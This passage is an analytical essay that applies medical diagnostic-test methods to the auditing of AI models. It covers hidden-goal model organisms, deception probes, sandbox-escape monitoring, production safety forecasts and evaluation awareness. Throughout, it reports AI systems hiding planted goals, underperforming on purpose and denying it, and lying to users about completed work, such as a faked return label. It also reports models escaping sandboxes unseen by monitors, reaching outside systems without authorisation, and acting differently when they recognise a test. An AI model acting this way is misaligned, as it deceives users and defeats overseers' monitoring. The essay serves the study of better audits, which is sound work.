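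How the models had learned their behaviour mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models taught by documents with the milder training against confession, but in only 22.2% on models taught by demonstrations with the stricter training. Text completion with a helper succeeded more than 80% of the time on models taught by documents, perhaps unsurprisingly, since those models had been trained to continue documents. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read the model's internal activity raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but slightly lowered it on models with the stricter training.

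### Groups already known to differ

Planting works less well for capabilities, because nobody can turn a weak model into an expert biologist to create a known case. Evaluators can instead use groups that already differ, such as experts and novices answering the same questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, comes with scores from expert virologists. If experienced virologists do no better than first-year students on a virology test, the test probably measures something else, such as careful reading, and there is no point in giving it to models.

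Besides knowing more virology, experts are older than first-year students, know more science in general and have read far more technical prose. Biologists from a neighbouring field would be a better comparison, because a gap between their scores and the virologists' would more likely reflect knowledge of virology. Either comparison would still test people, and the results may not carry over to models. A model might reach an expert's score because it saw the answers in training, and a model that answers like an expert might not be able to guide a novice through the work.

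Using models that everyone agrees are stronger or weaker solves the problem of testing people, but it makes the comparison too easy. Newer models outperform much older ones at almost everything, so nearly any benchmark will rank them correctly, even one that measures the wrong skill. People also usually rely on other benchmarks to agree on which model is stronger. Comparing two models of similar general ability, one trained on data without the relevant biology, would be more informative. Comparing strong models with weak ones is still a useful first check.

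If a benchmark can't separate even these models, the answer key may be wrong, the tasks may be far too easy or far too hard, or the scoring rule may be broken. The evaluator can find this out in an afternoon.

### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to find

The main objection to model organisms is that a planted behaviour may be easier or harder to find than one that arises in ordinary training. If planted behaviours are easier to find, an auditing tool that misses them in Phase I isn't worth trying on real models, and dropping it saves the expense Sackett and Haynes had in mind, but success is only weak evidence that a tool would work on real models. If they are harder to find, success is strong evidence, but dropping a tool because it failed could be a mistake.

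Much of the evidence suggests that model organisms are easier to detect than naturally occurring cases. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activity of 33 model organisms with that of the original models on the first few words of random web text. The difference alone often revealed the subject of the training. For a model trained on false facts about baking, it pointed to words such as "culinary", although the text was unrelated to baking. An AI agent that could see these traces was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces.

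Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested the objection more directly in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that all models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. One method worked the quirk into the data of a normal training stage, which is closer to how a real model would pick it up. An activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity, led to the right quirk in 41.1% of attempts on average across the methods, but in only 10.8% with the more realistic one. For models that had picked up the quirk from another model's answers, the figure was 16.3%. Contrary to the earlier result, mixing in unrelated data didn't reliably make a quirk harder to find. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the exact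 percentages may not carry over to large ones.

Phase I can also underestimate how well a tool detects a behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that training a behaviour into a model often damages its conversation and reasoning, and that this damage can hide the behaviour from some tools. They trained medical models to have biases about patients. A tool that reads internal activity revealed more about a racial bias in models that had kept more medical knowledge, but less about a gender bias in models that had kept more conversational ability. An evaluator therefore can't correct a Phase I result by subtracting a fixed amount for unrealistic cases.

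The builders of these models concede most of this. Anthropic replies that planted behaviours, however artificial, provide a known answer, and that nobody could measure what an audit misses without one. Sheshadri and colleagues add that nobody knows which training method best imitates future models, so auditors should try their tools on models trained in many ways. This is a good reason to distrust a tool that works on only one kind of model, as text completion largely did. But hidden goals that arise naturally might be harder to find than any in AuditBench, and adding more planted models can't rule that out. AuditBench would be a stronger test if it included models made by Szablewski and colleagues' realistic method.

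### Bad controls, tuned tools and uncounted false alarms

Controls should differ from cases only in lacking the condition. Treutlein and colleagues' benign models had also gone through extra training, and they misbehaved more than the commercial version of Claude. If the commercial version had been the control, the automated scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs, and the agent would have looked far better than it was. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) matches controls more strictly, pairing each of its five model organisms with a control trained on the same user prompts but with well-behaved answers.

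Accidents in training can also make cases easy to tell from non-cases. An early version of AuditBench had a bug in the data for the stricter training against confession, and many models trained on it would finish an answer and then write the user's reply. A scan flagged this in about a fifth of the transcripts, almost all from models with that training. An auditor comparing such models with clean ones could have used the glitch to pick out the cases without learning anything about their hidden behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

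A tool will also look better than it is if its makers tuned it on the models later used to test it, just as a BNP cut-off will if it is tested on the patients used to choose it. Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted their tools on 12 of the 56 models. One of those 12 is also their showcase example for sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into labelled features. In that example, sparse autoencoders raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. Anthropic likewise acknowledges that it used the 2025 auditing game both to develop its agents and to test them. Reporting results separately for behaviours that played no part in the tuning would remedy this.

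AuditBench's most serious gap as a Phase I study is that the agent never investigates a model without a planted behaviour. The agent is told that a planted behaviour exists and is allowed ten guesses. The success rates therefore estimate sensitivity under generous rules, and the study doesn't estimate specificity. An agent that listed flattery and self-promotion every time would score some successes without investigating anything. False alarms are also a real possibility, because models under honesty steering often reported faults they didn't have. To measure the false alarm rate, Sheshadri and colleagues could run the same agent on copies of Llama given the same amount of training on ordinary conversations, tell it that a hidden behaviour may or may not be present, and count how often it reports one.

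## Phase II: inferring the condition from the result

Suppose an evaluator adds the clean models that AuditBench lacks, and audits 50 models with a planted hidden goal and 50 without one. The audit flags 45 of the models with a hidden goal and 5 of the clean ones, so its sensitivity and specificity, which are Phase I figures, are both 90%. In Phase II, the evaluator starts from the result and asks how many of the flagged models have a hidden goal and how many of the cleared ones don't.

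In the same data, the audit flagged 50 models and was right about 45 of them, which gives a positive predictive value of 90%. It cleared the other 50 and was right about 45 of those, so the negative predictive value is also 90%.

Both predictive values depend on the evaluator's decision to test equal numbers of planted and clean models. The table compares that study with the same audit run on 1,000 ordinary models, 20 of which have a hidden goal. It assumes the audit is just as accurate on ordinary models, which is probably optimistic.

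| | 50 planted and 50 clean models | 1,000 models, 20 with a hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 45 | 18 |
| False alarms | 5 | 98 |
| Missed hidden goals | 5 | 2 |
| Correct clearances | 45 | 882 |
| Share of flags that are right | 90% | 16% |
| Share of clearances that are right | 90% | 99.8% |

There are now 49 clean models for every model with a hidden goal, so a 10% error rate on the clean ones produces far more false flags than there are hidden goals. The 99.8% is also less impressive than it looks, because an auditor who cleared every model without examining any would be right 98% of the time. The audit also still misses one hidden goal in ten.

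In general, if *p* is the share of subjects with the condition, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, then

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{Se \cdot p}{Se \cdot p + (1-Sp)(1-p)}$$

$$\text{negative predictive value} = \frac{Sp\,(1-p)}{Sp\,(1-p) + (1-Se)\,p}.$$

Doctors call *p* the pretest probability. Sackett and Haynes list five sources for it, including personal experience, population figures and the records of medical practices. Nobody has comparable records for hidden goals, so the 2% in the example is an assumption. The share of flags that are right would be 69% if 20% of models had a hidden goal, but less than 2% if 0.2% of them did.

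Fifty clean models are also too few to estimate the specificity precisely. With 5 false alarms in 50, the 95% interval runs from about 78% to 97%. At the assumed prevalence of 2%, the share of correct flags could be anywhere from 8% to 36%, even if the sensitivity were exactly 90%.

### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio measures how much a result should change one's mind, whatever the starting probability. It is the number of times more common a result is among subjects with the condition than among those without:

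$$LR_{+} = \frac{Se}{1-Sp}, \qquad LR_{-} = \frac{1-Se}{Sp}.$$

In the audit, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9, and a clearance has one of 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. Multiplying the odds of the condition before the test by the result's likelihood ratio gives the odds after it, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Before the audit, the odds of a hidden goal are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A flag raises them to 9 to 49, a probability of 9/58, or 16%. A clearance lowers them to 1 to 441, a probability of about 0.2%.

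A flagged model needs a second test. If another audit is equally accurate and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, a second flag multiplies the odds by 9 again, and the probability rises from 16% to 62%. Running the same audit twice would raise it much less, since whatever made a clean model look suspicious the first time would probably do so again.

### Ruling in and ruling out

Sackett and Haynes repeat two mnemonics that medical students learn for interpreting tests. SpPin means that a **p**ositive result on a highly **sp**ecific test rules the condition **in**, and SnNout means that a **n**egative result on a highly **s**e**n**sitive test rules it **out**. In the example, raising the audit's sensitivity to 100% would hardly make its flags more reliable, since only 17% of them would be right. Raising its specificity to 99.8% instead would cut the false alarms from 98 to 2, and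 90% of the flags would be right.

Each mnemonic uses only sensitivity or specificity, but what a result implies depends on both. Among referred patients, the BNP test had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 34%, so a low result had a likelihood ratio of 0.12/0.34, or about 0.35. Despite the high sensitivity, that left too much doubt to rule out a weak heart.

Easy tests of dangerous capabilities are better at ruling them out than at ruling them in. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would almost certainly pass a quiz on textbook biology, but so would many harmless models that have learned the textbooks. If, for example, 99% of dangerous models and 70% of harmless ones pass, and one model in ten is dangerous, a pass raises the probability of danger from 10% to only 14%, whereas a fail lowers it to about 0.4%.

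Once every new model passes the quiz, the results no longer reassure anyone. Evaluators can write a harder quiz, perhaps about experiments that have gone wrong, but new models may soon pass that too. To show that a model is dangerous, evaluators need a test that harmless models would fail.

The reassuring 0.4% depends on nearly all dangerous models passing. That assumption fails if the evaluators do too little to draw out a model's best performance. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from hacking. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one kind of memory flaw in a benchmark. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. If weak prompting made 50% of the dangerous models and 60% of the harmless ones fail the biology quiz, a fail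 would lower the probability of danger only from 10% to 8.5%.

A dangerous model can also fail because it recognises the test and underperforms on purpose, or because it lacks a skill that users later supply through extra training or better tools. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish only lower bounds on what a model can do. They allow an exception in principle for misuse by people, since a failed attempt is informative if the evaluators are better than any attacker at getting results from the model. They doubt that current evaluators are that good, and an attacker who obtained the model's weights would have much the same means as the evaluators. A rule-out claim should therefore describe the effort behind it and name the attackers it is supposed to outdo.

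### Cut-offs chosen after seeing the results

The audit's 90% figures are trustworthy only if the evaluator fixed the cut-off before seeing the scores. Even a worthless test can look moderately accurate if the evaluator chooses the cut-off afterwards. For example, if an audit assigns random scores to five models with a hidden goal and five without, and the evaluator then picks the cut-off that classifies the most models correctly, the audit will appear to be right 65% of the time on average, although its true accuracy is 50%. Nearly half of such studies will report 70% or better. With 50 models in each group, the average falls to 56%, so the bias is greater in small studies.

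The solution is to fix the cut-off and then test it on new subjects. Phillips, in *Towards evidence based medicine for paediatricians*, calls the first step derivation and the second validation. Phillips would derive the cut-off from patients like those seen in practice, such as feverish children arriving at a hospital. This is more realistic than Sackett and Haynes' comparison of severe cases with healthy people. Even so, Phillips treats the result as only a hint until a further study has applied the cut-off to patients whose diagnosis is uncertain. For an audit of hidden goals, the new subjects should be other models, preferably from other families and with goals that were not used to choose the cut-off.

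Choosing the best of many tests causes the same problem as choosing the best of many cut-offs. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect deception. They trained the probes on many different pairs of honest and dishonest instructions and tested them on ten datasets. The average area under the ROC curve was 0.689 for a standard probe, 0.721 for the single probe that did best on a small held-out sample, and 0.797 when they picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results.

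Some of the larger gain is probably real, because different probes seem to suit different kinds of deception. When Natarajan and colleagues picked the best of 16 probes on one half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% expected by chance. But the best probe usually differed between halves, so a user should expect less than 0.797.

### How much clear-cut cases inflate accuracy

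New subjects don't help if they are as easy to classify as the old ones. Medical researchers have estimated how much easy cases inflate a test's apparent accuracy by comparing studies of the same test that differ in design. They measure accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the likelihood ratio of a positive result divided by that of a negative one. For the audit it is 9 divided by 1/9, or 81.

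Across 218 evaluations of medical tests, those that compared sick people with a separate control group had diagnostic odds ratios three times as high, on average, as those that tested a clinical population (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5). Other shortcuts also inflated the odds ratios, by a factor of 2.2 when investigators checked positive and negative results against different reference standards, and by a factor of 1.3 when the person reading the reference standard knew the test result.

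In a later analysis of 487 other studies, the ratio was 4.9 for studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls, the design that Sackett and Haynes found "too encouraging". Only five studies had this design, and the 95% interval of 0.6 to 37 includes 1, which would mean no inflation. The average is a poor guide to any one test, because the effect was large for a blood test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about drinking.

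If the audit's diagnostic odds ratio were three times too high, its true value would be 27. Sensitivity and specificity, if equal, would each be about 84% instead of 90%, and the share of flags that are correct among the 1,000 models would fall from 16% to about 10%. Nobody appears to have made the same comparison for AI evaluations, and the factor could be quite different there. If planted goals are harder to find than natural ones, the audit's odds ratio would be too low instead of too high.

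### Recent deception detectors

Detectors meant to reveal when a model is lying now score very well in studies of this kind. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts labeled by whether the model had said something it believed to be false. They tested the probes on AI agents, some of which had instructions to carry out a secret task alongside the official one. On one set of tasks, the best probe had an area under the curve of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that could read only the agents' actions.

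Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny having this goal. Their probe caught 94% of the false denials with a false alarm rate of 2%, a likelihood ratio of 47. If one denial in fifty were false, about half of the flags would be right, a much higher share than in the invented audit. But the same model behaves normally with customers on the free plan, and the probe caught only 2% of its denials to them, again with a false alarm rate of 2%. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so an auditor who happened to pose as a free customer would learn nothing from the probe.

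A much simpler method did about as well as the probe across the study's eight models with hidden goals. The method was to ask each model whether it had been truthful and compare the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying a lie. Its median area under the curve was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

A probe can also have a large area under the curve but perform poorly at the cut-off a user needs. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do office and shopping tasks under pressure, such as a threat to the agent's future use, and checked whether their reports to the user were true. A probe for outright false claims had an area of 0.979 on transcripts from Google's Gemini models. At a cut-off with 2% false alarms it caught 57% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% only 19%. These figures may overstate the probe's performance, because the false alarm rate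 is per turn and the agents averaged 16 turns per run, which gives an honest run several chances to set off an alarm.

The base rate also varied widely between models in the study. An AI judge found deception in 24.8% of the runs it could classify for Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra and in none of the 472 for Claude Opus 5. If the probe caught 57% of deceptive runs and flagged 2% of honest ones for every model, about 90% of its flags would be correct for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only a third for GPT-6 Astra. For Claude Opus 5, nearly every flag would be a false alarm. The tasks were designed to tempt the agents to deceive, so presumably deception is rarer in ordinary work and a smaller share of flags would be correct there.

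In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) address rare misbehaviour by training probes on as few as one to ten bad examples. They found that adding many good examples usually helped, but their test sets were half good and half bad. That balance doesn't distort the measures they report, which are the area under the curve and the share of bad examples caught at a 1% false alarm rate. But readers have to work out the predictive value themselves. If one case in a thousand were bad, and a probe caught every bad case at that false alarm rate, only 9% of its flags would be correct.

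Accuracy can also collapse when the kind of lie changes. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained several types of probe mainly on ordinary lies and tested them on models that falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous. Most of the areas under the curve were between 0.12 and 0.16, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. Lies usually got lower scores than honest answers, so a flag from such a probe would be evidence of honesty. A probe trained on the same kind of lie reached about 0.95, which shows that the model's internal activity did differ between lies and honest answers. A user can't fix the other probes by reversing their scores, because on another dataset they usually scored lies higher than honest answers.

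### Labelling a statement as deceptive

All of these figures depend on the statements being labelled correctly. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have the labelled examples they need. They are mainly concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may instead have learned a reflex, much as a stick insect misleads predators without any such aim. To tell strategic deception from a reflex, researchers would have to vary the situation, for instance by making the listener sceptical, and see whether the behaviour adapts.

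Role play is another source of doubt. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent whom the president asks about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, but it also narrated its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK would label the reply dishonest, yet the model may have taken the prompt as a request for fiction. An instruction can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. A model that seems to be lying about its identity might therefore be honestly mistaken.

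Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of the problem by looking for statements that the model believes to be false, regardless of why it makes them. They infer the belief from what the model has just read, from what it says when it has no incentive to lie, or from what its training required it to learn. Smith and colleagues consider this approach promising, but point out that role play and changeable beliefs make falsehoods hard to label too.

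Zhang and colleagues compare an agent's report with the record of its actions, leaving aside beliefs about intent. In one of their cases, an agent couldn't open a return label, wrote its own text file under the original filename, and told the user that it had sent the printable label. The record shows that this report was misleading, but not whether the agent meant to mislead. Omissions and evasions require more judgement. The AI judge that applied the labels, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was also one of the nine models tested.

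When a detector and a label disagree, either could be wrong. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe had an area under the curve of only 0.63 on one model, which was trained to underperform at mathematics and deny it. They argue that the model didn't believe it had the goal of underperforming, so its denials were not lies and the probe was right. They support this by reporting that the area rose to 0.93 once the model was shown an example of its own behaviour. This is reasonable evidence, but researchers could explain away almost any miss by questioning the label, so they need a separate check like this one each time.

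Wrong labels distort the results most when the condition is rare. If 1% of the labels were wrong among the 1,000 models in the earlier example, about ten clean models would be labelled as having a hidden goal. A perfect detector would then appear to miss a third of the cases.

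## Phase III: testing where the answer is not yet known

In most Phase II studies of deception detectors, researchers knew the answer because they had planted the behaviour themselves. Phase III studies need subjects whose condition is still in doubt, such as a developer's newly trained models or the patients family doctors referred for the BNP study.

Sackett and Haynes list the requirements for such a study. The table gives each requirement and its equivalent for a test meant to identify hazardous AI systems.

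| Requirement | In a heart clinic | For an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| A consecutive series of subjects in real doubt | Every patient whom family doctors refer with suspected heart failure | Every system that comes up for a release decision, including those the developer later drops |
| The reference standard for everyone | All patients have the scan, whatever the blood test shows | All systems get the expensive check, including those the test clears |
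| Blinding in both directions | Whoever reads the scan doesn't know the BNP level, and the reverse | The people who score the test and those who do the expensive check don't see each other's results |
| Missing and indeterminate results counted | Spoiled blood samples stay in the report | Refusals, crashes and unscored runs stay in the report |
| A cut-off fixed beforehand | The investigators choose the abnormal level before the study | The evaluators fix the prompts, the grader and the threshold before they see any outcome |
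| Replication elsewhere | A second clinic uses the same cut-off | Another team applies the same threshold to other developers' models |

A clinic can easily assemble a consecutive series because new patients arrive every week. A developer releases only a few major models a year, so a sizeable series would take years or require several developers to cooperate. The series may also leave out important versions of each model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outside testers often received only the final version, shortly before release. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, when the developer's staff are already using an unfinished version.

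In AI evaluations, independence can fail in a way that has no medical counterpart, because a model can help work on the system that tests it. IAPS's policy paper *Evaluation Awareness* reports that developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the infrastructure for evaluating those same models.

Unscored runs can distort a result without anyone noticing. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined a public leaderboard on which a general-purpose agent trailed one built for an airline customer-service benchmark by 13 points on tasks that involved the airline's database. The general agent often ended its conversations in a way that never triggered the grader. Only about half of its runs got a score, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded those runs under the benchmark's rule, the gap closed.

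How refusals are counted can matter just as much. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, let models try to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the results for the weakest sandbox. When a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted to escape, it succeeded without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But the model refused in 64% of its runs, and counting those as runs without an escape lowers the rate to about 16%. The 45% figure is the right one for judging the monitor, while the 16% figure is the right one for judging how often this model would escape undetected under these conditions.

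Medical investigators can be strict about replication. Sackett and Haynes cite a study that combined medical history, examination and non-invasive tests to diagnose deep-vein clots. Although the results were similar at two centres in Canada and one in Italy, the investigators recommended further trials before the method was widely used.

### Checking mainly the systems that the test flags

The requirement that evaluators are most likely to break is the reference standard for everyone, because it costs the most and seems wasteful for systems that the test has cleared. Suppose 200 systems await release, 40 of them are hazardous, and the test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 75%. The evaluators give the expensive check to all 70 systems that the test flags but to only 13 of the 130 that it clears, chosen at random. On average, the numbers would come out like this:

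| | Hazardous | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, all checked | 30 | 40 |
| Cleared and checked | 1 | 12 |
| Cleared and never checked | 9 | 108 |

The evaluators see only the first two rows. The test flagged 30 of the 31 systems they know to be hazardous, so its sensitivity appears to be 97%. It cleared 12 of the 52 they know to be safe, so its specificity appears to be 23%. Partial verification has made a mediocre test look excellent for ruling hazards out and very poor for ruling them in. The predictive values are the same with or without the last row, because the evaluators checked a fair sample of both flagged and cleared systems. In either case, 43% of flags and 92% of clearances are correct.

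Evaluators who know what share of the cleared systems they checked can correct the figures. Each cleared system in the sample stands for ten, so the 1 hazardous system and the 12 others count as 10 and 120, and both accuracy figures return to 75%. But the corrected sensitivity depends heavily on a single hazardous system. The 95% confidence interval for one in 13 runs from 0.2% to 36%, which puts the sensitivity anywhere between 39% and 99%. About a third of such samples would contain no hazardous system at all, and the estimated sensitivity would then be 100%. The correction also fails if the evaluators pick the cleared systems that look most suspicious.

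A large search by Anthropic had this structure. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search behind that disclosure had overlooked some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Nobody reviewed the remaining 98%. A random sample of those transcripts might have revealed a kind of internet access that the scan couldn't recognise, though no sample of practical size would be likely to include an incident this rare.

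### When earlier tests have used up the evidence

A test's sensitivity or specificity can change with the mix of subjects, even if the original study was complete and blind. Epidemiologists call this a spectrum effect. Sackett and Haynes' appendicitis example comes from J. Wagner's unpublished data on more than 2,000 patients. The test was for tenderness in the lower right of the belly, and the reference standard was a pathologist's report after an operation, or recovery without an operation.

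| | Family practice | Surgical ward |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with appendicitis | 14% | 63% |
| Patients with tenderness | 21% | 82% |
| Specificity | 89% | 16% |
| Likelihood ratio of tenderness | 8 | 1 |
| Likelihood ratio of no tenderness | 0.2 | 1 |

Family doctors tended to refer patients with tenderness and keep the others. As a result, 84% of the patients who reached the ward with a healthy appendix had tenderness, which was partly why most of them had been referred. Because the referrals had already made use of the sign, it no longer helped hospital doctors tell who had appendicitis. The figures in the table imply that sensitivity was about 81% in both places, so sensitivity can stay the same while specificity falls sharply. Sackett and Haynes warn against applying a standard correction, because specificity does not always fall between family practice and hospital.

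AI developers filter in the opposite direction. A hospital receives the patients who tested positive, whereas a final audit before release receives the models that earlier tests cleared. This filtering is likely to lower the audit's sensitivity. Suppose 100 models have a hidden goal, and the developer drops the 80 that an automated screen catches. The final audit would also have caught 80 of the original 100, but the screen has already caught 75 of those. The audit therefore catches only five of the 20 models that reach it. Its sensitivity is 80% among all models with hidden goals, but 25% among those it receives.

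Retraining the flagged models instead of dropping them could make the problem worse if the training removes the signs that the screen detects but leaves the goal in place. Studies with planted behaviours don't reveal this problem when their models go straight to the audit. Evaluators have to test a final audit on models that have gone through all the earlier steps to learn how accurate it is in practice.

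### Forecasts of misbehaviour and what happened after release

No published study of an AI evaluation appears to meet all six requirements. The closest studies forecast how often a model will misbehave and compare the forecast with the rate in real use. OpenAI began this work, calling it production evaluations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the fullest version.

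Williams and colleagues take a random sample of conversations that users had with the previous model and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply. An AI grader then counts the replies that show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the release, the same grader, with the same instructions, grades real conversations with the new model. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. For the latest, GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, though the forecasts included a change they made to the method after the release.

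They compared the simulation with two methods that require fewer resources. One uses "challenging prompts", which had made earlier models misbehave. The other predicts that each rate will stay the same. Among rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparisons, and the challenging prompts did so in 7.

But readers of a forecast don't know in advance which rates will change that much. Across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than the assumption of no change in only 11, and on the scoring rule chosen beforehand it was no better (p = 0.66). It came closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed a lot and 3 of the 9 that didn't, so it looks more useful as a warning of large changes than as a general improvement on last month's figures. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of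 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, over three releases. But a forecast of no change would probably correlate strongly too, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every release.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release, so that the users' messages matched the period being forecast. Most of the error remained, which points to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that with a faithful environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. They have since fixed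 what they suspect was the main difference, and forecasts for later models will show whether they were right.

The study used subjects whose results were in real doubt, and the graders' instructions were fixed, but its reference standard is weaker. If the grader misses a certain kind of lie in the simulation, it will also miss it in real conversations, and the two rates will agree while both are too low. Partial verification is also hard for a developer to avoid, because a model that stays unreleased after an alarming forecast never produces a real rate to compare with the forecast. Although the study included many conversations, it followed only four related models from one company, and it left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files.

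Williams and colleagues tested the method on different conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that outside evaluators could also use. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Forecasts from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, versus 50% for guessing.

Coding agents are harder to simulate because the files and services they work with change. In a trial on about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI staff, a second AI model simulated the tools' responses. Another model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first, it mistook the simulated session for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. Once the simulator had the original code and records of past tool use, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the sessions were indistinguishable. This is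 evidence that the simulations are realistic, but the accuracy of the forecasts still needs to be checked separately.

Evaluations can also be too pessimistic. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports the opposite error. Staff trying out a model built for very long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the existing evaluations had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to the model. One such case shows that evaluations can miss failures, but calculating a miss rate would require counting all the models they had cleared.

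### Behaviours too rare for the sample

If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from a small sample by estimating the probability *p* of a harmful answer for each query. A query that produced a safe answer when the evaluator tried it may still have a *p* of one in a thousand.

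They then extrapolate from the most dangerous queries in the sample. Each query gets a score, and the scores of the worst queries follow roughly a straight line:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p), \qquad \log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b.$$

Here ψₙ is the score that only one query in *n* exceeds. The evaluator estimates *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores. Suppose the worst query in a hundred has a *p* of 0.01% and the worst in a thousand has 0.1%. The line then gives about 0.6% for the worst in 10,000 and 2% for the worst in 100,000, although the evaluator never tested that many queries.

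Jones and colleagues applied this to requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, their forecasts of the worst query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

Both sets of queries came from the same AI model, which was instructed to write such requests. The method therefore accounts for the difference in scale between testing and use, but assumes they differ in no other way. Real attackers may ask in ways the model never would, and they adapt when an attempt fails.

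### Models that recognise the test

A patient's BNP level does not depend on whether the patient knows about the blood test, but blood pressure rises in some people when a doctor takes it. An AI model may also behave differently because of evaluation awareness, its recognition that someone is testing it. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares this with psychology experiments in which people act differently once they know the test conditions.

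Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers a test, published in December, in which a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, which is weaker than believing that it was in one. In its own audits of the same model, Anthropic used a stricter measure, counting transcripts in which the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the result as 43%, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

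The trend isn't upward everywhere. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol expressed this kind of awareness in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The lower rate could mean that the newer model is less aware or that it puts less of its awareness into words.

None of these percentages measures how far test behaviour differs from real behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and 2% of the time when it thinks it is a test. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the evaluation will measure a rate of 2.8%, but the rate will be 10% for users the model never suspects of testing it. If a model misbehaves 10% of the time either way, the result will be accurate even if it recognises every test. cheema complains that Anthropic's report gives almost no information on the size or direction of this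 difference.

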